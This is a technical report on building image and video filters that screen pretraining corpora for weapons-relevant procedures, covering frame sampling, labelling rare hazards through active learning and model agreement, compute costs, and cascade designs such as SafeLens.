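The policies have little to do with weapons-relevant procedures. The illegal activities policy prohibits promoting weapon sales and showing arson, explosions or robbery, and the firearms policy prohibits showing guns. Neither policy mentions instructions for making anything.

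### Whether a higher frame rate helps

More frames per second can help when the hazard is brief. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 438 videos of household robots about to cause an accident, such as putting metal in a microwave. The videos came from a video generator or a physics simulator. The team's own system, HD-Guard, runs a small model at one frame per second. When that model flags possible danger, the system raises the frame rate and runs a larger model.

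The team tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 frames per second for the higher rate and measured a safety score for each. The score gives 100 points for a warning between the first visible sign of danger and 0.2 seconds before the accident becomes unavoidable, and fewer points for a later warning. It was 23.46 at 1 frame per second, peaked at 25.00 at 5, and was 24.88 at 10. The team attributes the decline to nearly identical frames, which add little information and cause more false alarms.

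Five frames per second beat one by only about a point and a half on a 100-point scale, and the gap between 5 and 10 is too small to mean much with 438 videos. The score also rewards speed, which a robot needs but a corpus filter doesn't. The accidents typically unfold within a second, whereas many steps of a procedure last much longer, so 5 frames per second (18,000 per hour) would be wasteful for most instructional videos. Every video in the benchmark contains a hazard, so the results do not show how often the system would flag harmless ones.

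HD-Guard's variable rate is more useful to a filter developer than its best rate. Suppose a first pass takes one frame every 30 seconds, or 120 per hour of video, and five of them look suspicious. A second pass could take one frame every two seconds for half a minute on either side of each suspicious frame, adding at most 150 frames. The total is 270 frames, compared with 1,800 if the filter took one every two seconds for the whole hour. The first pass samples at least one frame from every step that lasts 30 seconds or longer, so the main risk is that it fails to recognise a step as suspicious.

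The second pass should also keep some frames from earlier in the video. To save time, HD-Guard's larger model receives only the last two frames, and the team describes a hazard that the model missed because the necessary clue had appeared earlier. A filter would have the same problem with a procedure in which the label on a container is visible only in the first minute. Pu and colleagues also print the time in the corner of every frame, because models can read the numbers more reliably than they can judge when something happened. With these timestamps, the model in a filter could recognise that two neighbouring frames are half an hour apart.

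### Testing on long instructional videos

Neither SafeWatch-Bench nor HomeSafe-Bench has a category for long instructional footage. SafeWatch-Bench includes videos of up to 90 minutes, but its test videos average 61 seconds, the generated ones all last less than ten seconds, and the results are averaged over all lengths. The test videos have about 7.4 events each, so SafeWatch takes a frame roughly every eight seconds. At that interval it would rarely miss a 30-second step, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how it would perform on a one-hour video with a cap of 20 frames. *ExpVid* has relevant footage of real laboratory experiments, but it tests understanding of the procedures, not whether they are hazardous.

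Results on short videos can also mislead about how many frames a filter needs. In Wang and colleagues' tests of distributed harm, 64 frames were hardly better than 8. But in a one-hour video, going from 8 frames to 64 raises the chance of catching a 30-second step from 7% to 53%.

A developer can use harmless videos to test whether frame sampling limits a filter's recall. Annotators would collect one-hour recordings in which someone builds or repairs several things, and mark when a chosen step, such as threading the spokes of a wheel, begins and ends. The developer would then run the filter with 8, 20, 64 and 120 frames per video and compare its recall with the probability that at least one sampled frame shows the step. If recall rises with that probability, sampling is the limit and more frames will help. If recall levels off well below it, the model is failing to recognise the step in frames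 that show it.

The step has to occur naturally in the recording. Pasting a 30-second clip into an unrelated video would be quicker, but it would create two cuts, making the step far easier for a shot-based sampler to find than in an unbroken take.

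## Training labels when hazardous examples are rare

Many visual filters improve when trained on labelled examples, and all of them need labelled examples for testing. Labelled examples of weapons-relevant procedures are very hard to get because the pictures are rare, few people can judge them, and a collection that specialists had checked would itself be sensitive. Even the proxy papers that EleutherAI used are available only to researchers who apply for access.

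Labelling randomly chosen pictures would take far too long. If one picture in 50,000 is hazardous, a specialist would have to view about 5 million pictures to find 100 hazardous ones. At 30 seconds each, that is roughly 42,000 hours, or 21 years of full-time work.

### Anthropic's text filter

Anthropic had the same problem with text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe how the company built a filter for CBRN content without any labelled documents to test it on. The team tried six ways of scoring a document. The simplest counted names from a list of sensitive terms. Another compared how well two language models predicted the document, one of them specialised in harmful CBRN text. The two best methods both relied on a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful:

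- The **prompted classifier** was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, with instructions to flag anything that violated the constitution.
- The **fine-tuned classifier** was a much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled harmful and harmless text.

The team compared the methods on test documents it generated itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. A "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests, wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge. The prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94.

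Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much computation, so the team used the small classifier instead. It also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second stage, and using the list of sensitive names alongside the small classifier. The team then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. It drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of documents.

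The two-stage filter, which included the better scorer, didn't lower the model's score on WMDP questions. It raised the score slightly. The list of names made no consistent difference. The small classifier alone worked best, cutting accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing yields 25%. Measured as a share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, the reduction is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

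At that setting, the filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose. The results for mathematics were noisier across settings. Filtering had a real but modest effect on CBRN knowledge, partly because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance.

### Why the synthetic test was misleading

Anthropic's team suspects that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones it used to rank the classifiers. It also suggests that a prompt may convey harm less precisely than labelled examples do. If the second stage could have overruled the first, it would have returned hazardous documents to the corpus whenever they looked unlike model-written answers.

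The synthetic test had other weaknesses. All the documents were answers to exam questions, whereas web pages include forum posts, patents and lecture notes. The harmful and harmless documents came from different versions of a model and from different question sets, so a classifier could have separated them partly by style or subject. The synthetic scores didn't predict the outcome of the final evaluation, even though it also used WMDP questions.

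The choice of test documents also explains why the precision of EleutherAI's blocklist was 58% on one test set and 44% on another. The second set included web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B, all of which the blocklist had flagged. Llama labelled only about 11% of these nearly 75,000 pages as hazardous. If those labels are correct, the blocklist's precision on ordinary web text is far below either published figure.

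Synthetic images can help rule out a filter that fails on obvious cases, but a two-point difference between good filters on these images means little. A developer choosing between two image filters could run both over the same sample of the real corpus and ask specialists to label only the pictures on which the filters disagree. The other pictures can't affect which filter makes fewer mistakes.

### Figures from open papers

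A developer can start with harmless proxies. *Deep Ignorance* did this for text, and the mix of its training data shows how far a limited amount of expert judgement can stretch:

| Source of training documents | Labelled as proxy knowledge | Labelled as other text |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the WMDP collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Copies rewritten as lectures, exams and articles | 45,801 | 18,575 |
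| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |

Experts directly selected fewer than a quarter of the 67,517 proxy documents. The team kept all copies of a paper in the same part of the dataset, because testing a classifier on a rewritten copy of a paper it had trained on would inflate its score.

The image version would use figures from the same kind of paper. The developer would extract each figure with its caption and take figures from general science papers as harmless examples. The developer would then vary the format by redrawing some figures, placing some on slides and photographing others. All versions of a figure would again have to stay in the same data split.

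The published evidence for this approach comes from text, and figures are harder to label than papers. An expert can select a paper by its topic, but many of its figures may be bar charts or photographs of equipment that contain no hazardous information. Labelling every figure as hazardous would train a classifier to flag these harmless images too.

### Labels carried over from the surrounding text

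The text around a figure can help to sort the useful figures from the rest. A developer with a text hazard classifier could do this in four steps:

1. Split each page into short passages and score each passage.
2. Link every figure to its caption and to the paragraphs that mention it.
3. Label a figure hazardous if its linked text scores very high and harmless if the entire page scores very low. Leave everything in between unlabelled.
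4. Ask a specialist to check a small sample of each group.

If a paper on building bicycle wheels has 12 figures and two of them show how to thread the spokes, applying the paper's label to every figure would produce 10 wrong labels. Labeling each figure from its linked text would produce only one wrong label if that text describes threading for three figures, including the right two. The linked passages must be short for this to work. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once, which is as long as many whole papers.

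Carried-over labels also miss hazardous figures on pages with bland text, which would enter the training set as harmless examples. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) used OpenImages, a collection of Flickr photographs with similarly incomplete labels. It treated every photograph without a positive label for a class as a negative, although some probably did show that class. With 2,000 labels per class, the classifiers reached a mean average precision of about 0.40, compared with 0.70 on the more fully labelled ImageNet. This measure is 1 when a classifier ranks every positive above every negative. The OpenImages classes were also much rarer, so missing labels explain only part of the gap. The classifiers still improved as people labelled more pictures, which suggests that imperfect labels are good enough for a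 first version.

### Generated images

Ant Group filled gaps in the training data for *SingGuard* with synthetic examples, including pairs of harmful and harmless pictures and texts. A second labelling pass then checked them.

Generated examples work well when they contain the feature that the classifier has to learn. Artificial transitions raised the F1 score of Souček and Lokoč's shot detector by more than ten points, because joining two clips produces a real cut. A generated diagram of a procedure, however, may have the right boxes and arrows but the wrong content. A classifier trained on such diagrams would learn the general look of technical diagrams, which harmless textbook diagrams share.

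A generator that drew accurate hazardous diagrams would solve the shortage of hazardous examples but would itself be dangerous. Anthropic could write harmful test documents because it had a model without refusals and could keep that model private. Few dataset builders have that option.

Rendering the proxy papers as page images is safer because the words stay the same, so the original labels remain correct. This would cover hazardous images that are mostly writing, but not drawings or footage of someone at work. Generated pictures may be more useful as harmless lookalikes, since mistakes in a harmless diagram don't make it hazardous.

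### Active learning from a few seed images

In **active learning**, a classifier helps choose which items people label next, so that they spend little time on items that teach it nothing. The usual version scores the whole collection after every round of labelling, which is slow with billions of pictures. The method that Coleman and colleagues developed, called SEALS, considers only pictures that resemble ones people have already labelled:

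1. Compute an embedding for every picture and build an index that finds similar embeddings quickly.
2. Start with 5 pictures that show the concept and 95 random ones that don't.
3. Look up the 100 nearest neighbours of each labelled picture. These are the candidates.
4. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings of the labelled pictures.
5. Use the classifier to choose 100 candidates for people to label, add the neighbours of those 100 to the candidates, and return to step 4.

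The team stopped at 2,000 labels per concept and compared several rules for choosing candidates in step 5. Taking the highest-scoring candidates finds the most positives. Taking those with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is most uncertain, is usually better for training. A third rule, information density, gives priority to uncertain pictures that also resemble many other candidates.

On ImageNet, where each concept made up at most 0.2% of about 640,000 pictures, SEALS with the highest-score rule found 74.2% of all positives within 2,000 labels, compared with 74.5% when the rule scored the entire collection each time. On OpenImages, where the classes made up between 0.002% and 0.088% of 6.8 million pictures, both versions found about 35%, although SEALS considered less than 1% of the pictures.

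The team also tested the method on 10 billion images from an internet company, with hired annotators. A selection round took seconds on one machine, so a specialist would hardly have to wait between batches. Scanning all the images took minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores.

These results give a rough idea of how many pictures a specialist would have to view to find 100 positives:

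| Collection | Share of positives | Random viewing | With SEALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average ImageNet concept | 0.2% | 50,000 | about 300 |
| An OpenImages class with 1,000 positives | 0.015% | 680,000 | about 570 |
| A class as rare as the rarest in OpenImages | 0.002% | 5,000,000 | about 4,200 |

The first row uses the information density rule, the only one with published results for small numbers of labels. An average ImageNet concept has about 1,280 pictures, and this rule found 4.8% of them (61 pictures) within 200 labels and 13.5% (173) within 500. Finding 100 positives should therefore take about 300 labels. The highest-score rule would probably need fewer.

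The other two rows assume that the average recall of 35% applies to each class and that positives turn up at a steady rate. Labeling 2,000 pictures would then find 48 of the 136 positives in a class. If a larger corpus had the same rate, finding 100 positives would take about 4,200 labels. The number of labels needed could be much higher or lower, but a specialist could label even 20,000 pictures in about a month of full-time work, compared with 21 years for random viewing.

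### Where active learning may fail

SEALS works best when pictures of a concept look alike. In OpenImages, it did much better on "monster truck" and "blackberry" than on "meal" and "electric blue", whose pictures are scattered across the embedding space. Weapons-relevant procedures are probably more like "meal", because a photograph of a whiteboard, a flowchart and a video frame can all show the same steps. A developer could use a separate set of seeds for each format, but the search would still miss hazardous pictures that resemble none of the seeds. A rising count of positives is therefore not evidence that the search has found them all.

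The embeddings are another weak point, because a hazardous diagram and a textbook diagram may have nearly the same embedding. The specialist's labels would still be useful for training an image guard model that processes the images in more detail.

Near-duplicates also waste labels. The highest-score rule worked poorly for training classifiers on the 10 billion images, which the team attributes to the many redundant pictures. Grouping near-duplicates with a perceptual hash before labeling would reduce this waste.

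Other studies disagree about which selection rules work when examples are extremely rare. Coleman and colleagues found that the core-set approach, which chooses pictures to cover the whole collection evenly, never beat random sampling, because rare concepts occupy so little of the collection. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) built artificially unbalanced sets from two open datasets and found that core-set and uncertainty-based selection usually beat random sampling, even at high imbalance. It tested a different task, marking the exact pixels that belong to an object or defect, so both results may be right. It also found that active learning became less efficient under strong label shift, a change in class proportions between datasets.

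There is less evidence for newer encoders. According to *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026), earlier research on active learning with foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) had not systematically tested unbalanced classes or wrong labels, both of which would occur in a weapons filter's training data.

### Agreement among several models

Ant Group labelled most of SingGuard's data without people. For datasets that already had labels, a program translated each label into the categories of SingGuard's policy, and a model then checked the new label against the policy. Items that failed this check were relabelled, and ambiguous ones joined a pool of hard cases with the unlabelled data.

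For that pool, several large open models, including Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-4.5V, labelled each item according to a written guideline. The team kept an item only if each model answered consistently and the models agreed with one another. It then checked the remaining items twice, first on whether they were safe or unsafe and then on their exact category. It discarded items that failed the first check. Items that failed only the second went back to the hard cases or became starting points for synthetic data.

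In Ant Group's internal test, the safe-or-unsafe labels were more than 90% accurate, but at that accuracy most of the positive labels for a rare hazard can still be wrong. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show how to build a bicycle wheel, and the models label 90% of both kinds correctly. They will label 90 of the wheel-building pictures as positive, but also 990 of the others, so only 8% of the positive labels will be right. If a nearest-neighbour search had first produced a set in which half the pictures showed wheel-building, 90% of the models' positive labels would be right. Automatic labelling is therefore much more useful after active learning than before it.

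Dropping items that models label differently makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes many borderline cases, which a hazard filter most needs to learn. A developer could instead send those items to specialists, who should also check some of the unanimous labels because models can agree on a wrong answer.

### Removing bad labels with influence scores

A developer with many automatic labels can also look for those that harm training and delete them. Nahin and colleagues did this with the public part of SafeWatch's video dataset after finding labelling errors in it, such as a "safe" label on a video with unverified medical claims.

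Their method estimates how each training example affects a model's mistakes on a small, trusted validation set. The influence of training example i on validation example j is

I(i, j) = ∇ℓ(i) · ∇ℓ(j)

Here ℓ is the model's error on an example, and ∇ℓ is its gradient, which lists how the error would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. The dot product is positive when a training step that reduces the error on i also reduces it on j, and negative when that step increases the error on j. The team first fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter VLM on the noisy data, then computed these influence scores from the gradients of its last layer. It kept a video only if its average influence was positive on validation videos of the same category and not negative on the whole validation set.

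Filtering left 48,337 videos. Nahin and colleagues describe this as 2.4% of SafeWatch's 2 million, but only about 130,000 videos were public, so the filter kept more than a third of what it processed. Their complete system reached an average accuracy of 76.7% when trained on the selected videos and 73.9% when trained on the unfiltered set. The gain is useful but small, and the 535 test videos were all generated clips that averaged six seconds.

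The second rule could delete correctly labelled examples of rare hazards. Suppose a validation set has two pictures of wheel-building and eight harmless ones. A correctly labelled training picture of wheel-building has an influence of +4 and +2 on the two wheel-building pictures and −1 on each harmless one. Its average influence is +3 within its own category but −0.2 over all ten pictures, so the filter would delete it. A developer could drop the second rule for hazardous examples or give each category equal weight in the average.

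Nahin and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may also remove correctly labelled videos. The filter depends on a correctly labelled validation set, and theirs had only 30 videos of illegal activities. For a weapons filter, specialists could help more by carefully labelling a few hundred validation pictures than by adding the same number to a large training set, because one wrong validation label can affect the decision on every training picture.

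## What screening costs and how cascades reduce it

A trained filter still has to process every item in the corpus. A guard model that takes a fraction of a second per picture needs decades of computation for billions of pictures. Cascades make this practical, but they can also miss hazardous items.

### Cost per item

The table gives the time that one accelerator chip spends on one item. The A100, H100 and B200 are successive generations of Nvidia chips, so equal times on different chips do not mean equal costs. An H100 is rated to do about three times as many calculations per second as an A100.

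| Method | Item | Time per item | Chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ hash | Image | No accelerator needed | Ordinary processor | Lib.rs |
| CLIP-style embedding | Image | About 0.001 s | A100 | Estimate from model size |
| Small VLM that writes a caption, as a stand-in for OCR | Frame | About 0.09 s | B200 | Nahin and colleagues |
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | Image | 0.075 s | A100 | Helff and colleagues |
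| LlavaGuard 7B | Image | 0.26 to 0.34 s | A100 | Helff and colleagues |
| SafeLens, fast stage | Short clip | 0.04 s | B200 | Nahin and colleagues |
| SafeLens, slow stage | Short clip | 5.02 s | B200 | Nahin and colleagues |
| Text filter, by time on the cluster | Document | 0.025 s | H100 | EleutherAI |
| Text filter, by calculations needed | Document | About 0.0003 s | H100 | EleutherAI |

Hashing is the cheapest method. *yume-pdq* (Lib.rs, 2025) computes and compares PDQ hashes using the fast vector instructions of ordinary processors. Comparing 10 billion pictures with a list of 10,000 hashes requires 100 trillion comparisons, which would take one processor core about 28 hours at a billion comparisons per second.

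The CLIP figure is an estimate. A model needs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it processes. A large CLIP-style image encoder has about 300 million parameters and divides a picture into 256 patches, each processed as a token, so one picture takes about 150 billion calculations. In EleutherAI's training runs, an H100 averaged 558 trillion calculations per second. If an A100 runs at a third of that speed, it would embed a picture in a little under 0.001 seconds.

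Helff and colleagues timed the small LlavaGuard model at 0.075 seconds per image and described it as 347% faster than the large one. The large model takes about 3.5 or 4.5 times as long, depending on how one reads that percentage.

The OCR row is the least certain. SafeLens, the video guard from Nahin and colleagues, captions frames with a small VLM called Florence-2-Large, which takes 0.55 seconds for a clip of about six frames, or about 0.09 seconds per frame. A dense page would probably take longer unless the developer processed many at once, because the model would have to write hundreds of words instead of a caption.

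### Two ways to count the cost of text filtering

The two text rows describe the same filter but differ by a factor of about 75. EleutherAI ran the filter for about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 0.025 GPU-seconds for each of the 410 million pretraining documents. The filtering passes needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which would take only about 38 GPU-hours at the speed the chips reached in training. The chips probably spent most of the 1.5 days waiting for the string search or for documents to load, or working on small batches.

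How filtering compares with training also depends on the measure. One training run took about 15,632 H100-hours, so the filter occupied its cluster for about 18% as long. Measured in calculations, the whole pipeline added 0.83% to training, and the filtering passes alone added 0.25%.

Most of that 0.83% went on preparation. Generating synthetic documents with Llama accounted for about half of the computation, labelling web pages with Llama for 17%, and training the classifier for 2%. A developer does this preparation once, however large the corpus. An image filter would need similar one-time preparation, but running it over the corpus would probably account for a much larger share of the computation.

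### Screening ten billion images

Running the small LlavaGuard model on 10 billion images would take

10,000,000,000 × 0.075 s = 750,000,000 s ≈ 208,000 A100-hours

The run would take almost nine days on a cluster of 1,000 A100s. At an assumed $2 per A100-hour, it would cost about $417,000, not far below the $476,000 compute contract that covered all of EleutherAI's pretraining runs. The large LlavaGuard model would take 720,000 to 930,000 A100-hours.

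A million hours of video sampled at one frame per second contains 3.6 billion frames, which the small model would take 75,000 A100-hours to rate. The 80 million videos that Hochlehnert and colleagues collected would take about a million A100-hours at the same frame rate, or about 33,000 at 20 frames per video.

The ratio of image to text screening time depends on which text figure is used. An image takes 0.075 seconds on an A100, or roughly 0.025 seconds on an H100. That equals the cluster time per text document, but it is about 80 times what the text filter's calculations would need at full speed. The true ratio is probably between 1 and 80, because an image run would also have idle chips.

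Screening images with the small guard would take nearly as much compute as training on them. Ten billion images at 256 tokens each are 2.56 trillion tokens, nearly five times what each of EleutherAI's models trained on. Training a model the size of EleutherAI's on these images would take about 73,000 H100-hours, ignoring captions and the image encoder. Screening them would take the equivalent of roughly 70,000 H100-hours.

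Screening adds proportionally less compute as models grow, because the guard uses the same compute per image whatever the size of the model being trained. Training a model ten times larger on the same images would take about 730,000 H100-hours, and screening would add less than a tenth to that.

### Decoding, storage and network

EleutherAI left CPU work out of its calculation because it was so cheap. CPU work may cost more for images, because a program has to read each one from storage, decode it and resize it before a model can process it. The figures below assume round numbers and show only the scale of the costs.

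If images average 100 kilobytes, 10 billion of them take up one petabyte, and moving them at 10 gigabytes per second would take about 28 hours. If decoding and resizing an image takes 10 milliseconds on one processor core, the whole set takes about 28,000 core-hours.

These costs are small compared with 208,000 GPU-hours but matter more for a faster filter. A GPU that embeds 1,000 images per second needs ten processor cores and 100 megabytes of data per second to keep it supplied. With fewer cores, the GPU sits idle part of the time, and a faster GPU would not shorten the run.

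Video takes more decoding per frame used. Most video files store a few complete frames and record the others as changes from their neighbours, so sampling one frame per second often requires decoding many of the frames in between. A million hours at 24 frames per second contain 86 billion frames. If one core decodes 500 frames per second, decoding them all takes 48,000 core-hours. At two megabits per second, the files would fill about 900 terabytes. Using only the complete frames would avoid most of the decoding, but the developer could not choose the interval between them.

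Anyone who trains on the images has to store and decode them anyway, so screening them costs least during that preparation. The developer should also keep the embeddings, because if the policy changes, it can score them against new prompts in minutes or hours without decoding any images. At 768 two-byte numbers each, embeddings for 10 billion images take up about 15 terabytes, compared with a petabyte for the images.

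### The expected cost and recall of a cascade

In a three-stage cascade, let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the costs of one item at each stage. Let p₁ be the share of all items that the first stage escalates, and p₂ the share of those that the second stage escalates. Every item incurs c₁, a share p₁ also incurs c₂, and a share p₁p₂ incurs c₃, so the expected cost per item is

c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

Recall multiplies in the same way, because the filter removes a hazardous item only if every stage flags it:

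R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Here r₂ is the second stage's recall on the hazardous items that the first stage escalated, and r₃ is the third stage's recall on those the second stage escalated. If the three stages' recalls are 95%, 90% and 95%, the cascade catches only 81% of hazardous items, even though each stage may look good on its own.

The next table applies the cost formula to 10 billion images, using 0.001 seconds for a CLIP-style model, 0.075 for the small guard and 0.3 for the large one:

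| Design | Time per image | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard on every image | 0.075 s | 208,000 |
| CLIP, then small guard on 8.42% | 0.0073 s | 20,300 |
| CLIP, then small guard on 1% | 0.00175 s | 4,900 |
| CLIP, then small guard on 1%, then large guard on a tenth of those | 0.00205 s | 5,700 |

Escalating only 1% of the images to the guard cuts compute by a factor of about 43. Of the remaining 4,900 hours, CLIP takes 2,800 and the guard 2,100. Escalating fewer images would therefore save little more, and a developer with spare compute would do better to lower the first threshold and recover some recall.

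One per cent may be too low. The 8.42% in the table is the share of pretraining documents that EleutherAI's blocklist flagged, and that blocklist could rely on specialist terms. A broad prompt for laboratory scenes and technical diagrams might flag a similar share or more. At 8.42%, the cascade would still take only a tenth of the time of the guard alone.

The large guard adds only 800 A100-hours because it processes just 10 million images. At that volume, a developer could use a much larger model or several prompts per image. The first stage is then more likely to limit accuracy.

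### SafeLens

SafeLens is a published cascade with measured speed and accuracy at each stage. Nahin and colleagues designed it for video moderation, with six categories of harm and a "safe" category. It processes a video as follows:

1. It samples between 2 and 20 frames, at most one per second.
2. A 2-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, processes the frames and the policy once, without writing anything.
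3. A small classifier called a probe takes the model's internal values for the last 100 tokens and gives each of the seven categories a probability.
4. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens returns that category and stops.
5. Otherwise, Florence-2-Large captions each frame. The VLM then receives the frames, captions and probabilities, writes out its reasoning and chooses a category.

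Steps 2 to 4 take about 0.04 seconds on a B200, nearly all of it in the VLM. The slow stage takes about 5.02 seconds, including 4.45 seconds to generate the reasoning and the answer. Both stages use the same VLM, so the difference comes mostly from how much text it generates. A developer who needs only a score from an image guard could likewise stop the model before it generates a rationale.

SafeLens averaged 1.76 seconds per clip on the test set. By the cascade formula, 0.04 + p × 5.02 = 1.76, so it must have sent about 34% of the clips to the slow stage.

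Nahin and colleagues also varied the threshold on 644 validation clips. The table shows the share of clips that the probe decided alone, its accuracy on them and the average time that the formula predicts:

| Threshold | Decided by the probe | Accuracy on those clips | Predicted time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% | 0.20 s |
| 0.6 | 92.6% | 87.1% | 0.41 s |
| 0.7 | 86.0% | 88.8% | 0.74 s |
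| 0.8 | 79.5% | 91.2% | 1.07 s |
| 0.9 | 67.4% | 94.9% | 1.68 s |

The measured times were 0.41 seconds at a threshold of 0.6 and 1.7 seconds at 0.9, so the formula fits well.

A higher threshold makes the probe's own decisions more reliable but takes more time, and it did not make the complete system more accurate on this set. Average accuracy was between 82.0% and 82.9% for thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, and it was highest at 0.6. Even at 0.9, the probe was confidently wrong on about 22 of the 644 clips and did not pass them to the slow stage.

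The validation scores may be flattering, because the team had used the same clips to select its training data. On 535 unseen clips, the slow stage did help:

| Configuration | Time per clip | Average accuracy | Illegal activities | Safe clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 0.04 s | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% |
| Slow stage on every clip | 5.02 s | 76.7% | 70.5% | 78.4% |
| Cascade at a threshold of 0.9 | 1.76 s | 76.7% | 70.5% | 79.5% |

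The cascade matched the slow stage's accuracy in about a third of the time. It was 3.6 points more accurate than the fast stage alone but took 44 times as long. Much of the gain came from misinformation, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 76.4%. The cascade was slightly worse than the fast stage on illegal activities, though that category had only 26 clips, and it wrongly flagged 20.5% of the safe clips, compared with 12.4% for the fast stage. The fast stage alone would be a better choice than the cascade for a corpus in which nearly everything is harmless.

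Replacing Qwen3-VL-2B with a 450-million-parameter model for reasoning in the slow stage cut that stage's time from about 5.4 seconds to about 3 on the validation clips. The change lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on those clips and by 2.9 points on the unseen clips.

The time savings would probably be smaller in a large corpus run. On the validation clips, the cascade cut processing time by more than 90%, but at a threshold of 0.6 it cut calculations by only 37%, from the slow stage's 16.6 trillion per clip to 10.5 trillion. Writing text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's capacity idle when it processes a single clip. A developer who ran many clips together would use more of that capacity, so the slow stage would take less time per clip and the cascade would save less.

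Screening Hochlehnert and colleagues' 80 million videos would take about 900 B200-hours with the fast stage alone, about 39,000 with the cascade and about 112,000 with the slow stage alone. These estimates are low because the videos are much longer than the test clips, so SafeLens would sample the full 20 frames from most of them.

### Choosing which parts of a video to check

SafeLens decides how much effort to spend on each video. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied how to spend a fixed amount of effort within one video. They considered a video generator that shows viewers each short chunk as soon as it is ready, so a check at the end comes too late. They measured exposure, the average number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the system stops the video.

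The cheap stage is a small network that takes the generator's internal values for each chunk and gives it a score. If the score passes a threshold, a video-language model checks the finished chunk. The team tested 599 generated videos of 81 frames, of which 225 came from harmless prompts:

| Method | Harmful frames shown | Frames checked per harmless video |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.25 | 0 |
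| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 |
| Image classifier on every frame | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Video model on chunks chosen by the cheap score | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |

Choosing chunks by score removed nearly all the exposure with about a fifteenth of the checking. The lightweight stage's ranking made this possible, since a random control with the same amount of checking removed little exposure. When the team increased checking to about 40 frames per harmless video, exposure fell to 0.91, the same as when checking everything.

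Time per video fell much less, from 1.85 to 0.56 seconds. Most of the test videos came from unsafe prompts, and unsafe videos trigger many more checks. A web corpus contains few hazardous videos, so the reduction there should be closer to fifteenfold.

The number of frames screened can also be a misleading measure of cost. The image classifiers took 2,457 milliseconds per chunk, while the video model took 322 for the same number of frames. In the cascade, the video model was faster than the image classifiers and left less exposure to harmful frames (2.35 against 8.26). Developers should therefore set budgets in GPU-hours.

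The labels came from an automatic system that included the same video model, which could favour the methods that use that model. To check this, the team had 50 people judge 790 chunks without knowing the automatic labels. The methods ranked in the same order on the 70 complete videos in that sample, where exposure was 48.6 frames with no check, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with the cascade and 1.2 with the video model checking everything.

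Harm that depends on the order of events required checking more frames. With about 5 frames checked per harmless video, the cascade left 3.27 harmful frames for sequences of actions and 2.12 for harm visible in a single frame. With 20 frames checked, it left 0.82 and 1.11, respectively. Weapons-relevant procedures are closer to sequences of actions, so a developer would probably need to check more chunks than a moderator of violent imagery.

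Longer videos also require checking more frames. When the videos were three times as long, checking about 7 frames per harmless video left 8.78 harmful frames, and checking about 20 left 3.76.

The lightweight stage can fail on new kinds of video. In one test, where the prompt switched to an unsafe request partway through, the cascade left 6.63 harmful frames, compared with 9.66 for random checks and 1.48 for running the video model on every chunk. The lightweight stage's score rose too slowly because the generator's internal values still reflected the harmless opening. In another test, where the requests never named the harm, retraining the lightweight stage on similar videos cut the number of harmful frames from 3.89 to between 2.64 and 2.81.

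A corpus developer could not copy this fast stage directly. It takes only 1.8 milliseconds per chunk because it uses values the generator has already computed, and downloaded video comes without those values. The nearest substitute would be the SafeLens probe or a CLIP-style model, and running either over the frames would take additional compute.

The method for setting the threshold does carry over. Cao and colleagues scored a set of harmless videos, took each video's highest score, and chose a threshold that only a small share exceeded. For a target of 1% and 999 harmless samples, that is the 990th-lowest score. A developer can do this with a random sample of the corpus, since almost all of it is harmless. The threshold is less accurate when the sample is small. With 112 calibration videos and a target of 1%, 3.5% of harmless videos exceeded the threshold, which would more than triple the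 guard's workload in the budget above.

### When two stages make the same mistakes

Adding a stage helps only if it corrects mistakes that the other makes. Suppose a test set contains 100 pictures that show how to build a bicycle wheel and 10,000 that don't. Two models each catch 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag 100 of the others. A cascade removes a picture if both models flag it. The developer could instead run both models on everything and remove a picture if either flags it:

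| Overlap of errors | Rule for removal | Wheel-building pictures caught | Other pictures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Both flag it | 81 | 1 |
| Independent errors | Either flags it | 99 | 199 |
| Identical errors | Both flag it | 90 | 100 |
| Identical errors | Either flags it | 90 | 100 |

When the two models' errors are independent, the cascade loses some recall but restores almost every harmless picture that the first model flagged. If the models make identical errors, the cascade does exactly as well as one model alone, and the money spent on the second is wasted. Running both models on every picture would not help in that case, because both miss the same 10 pictures.

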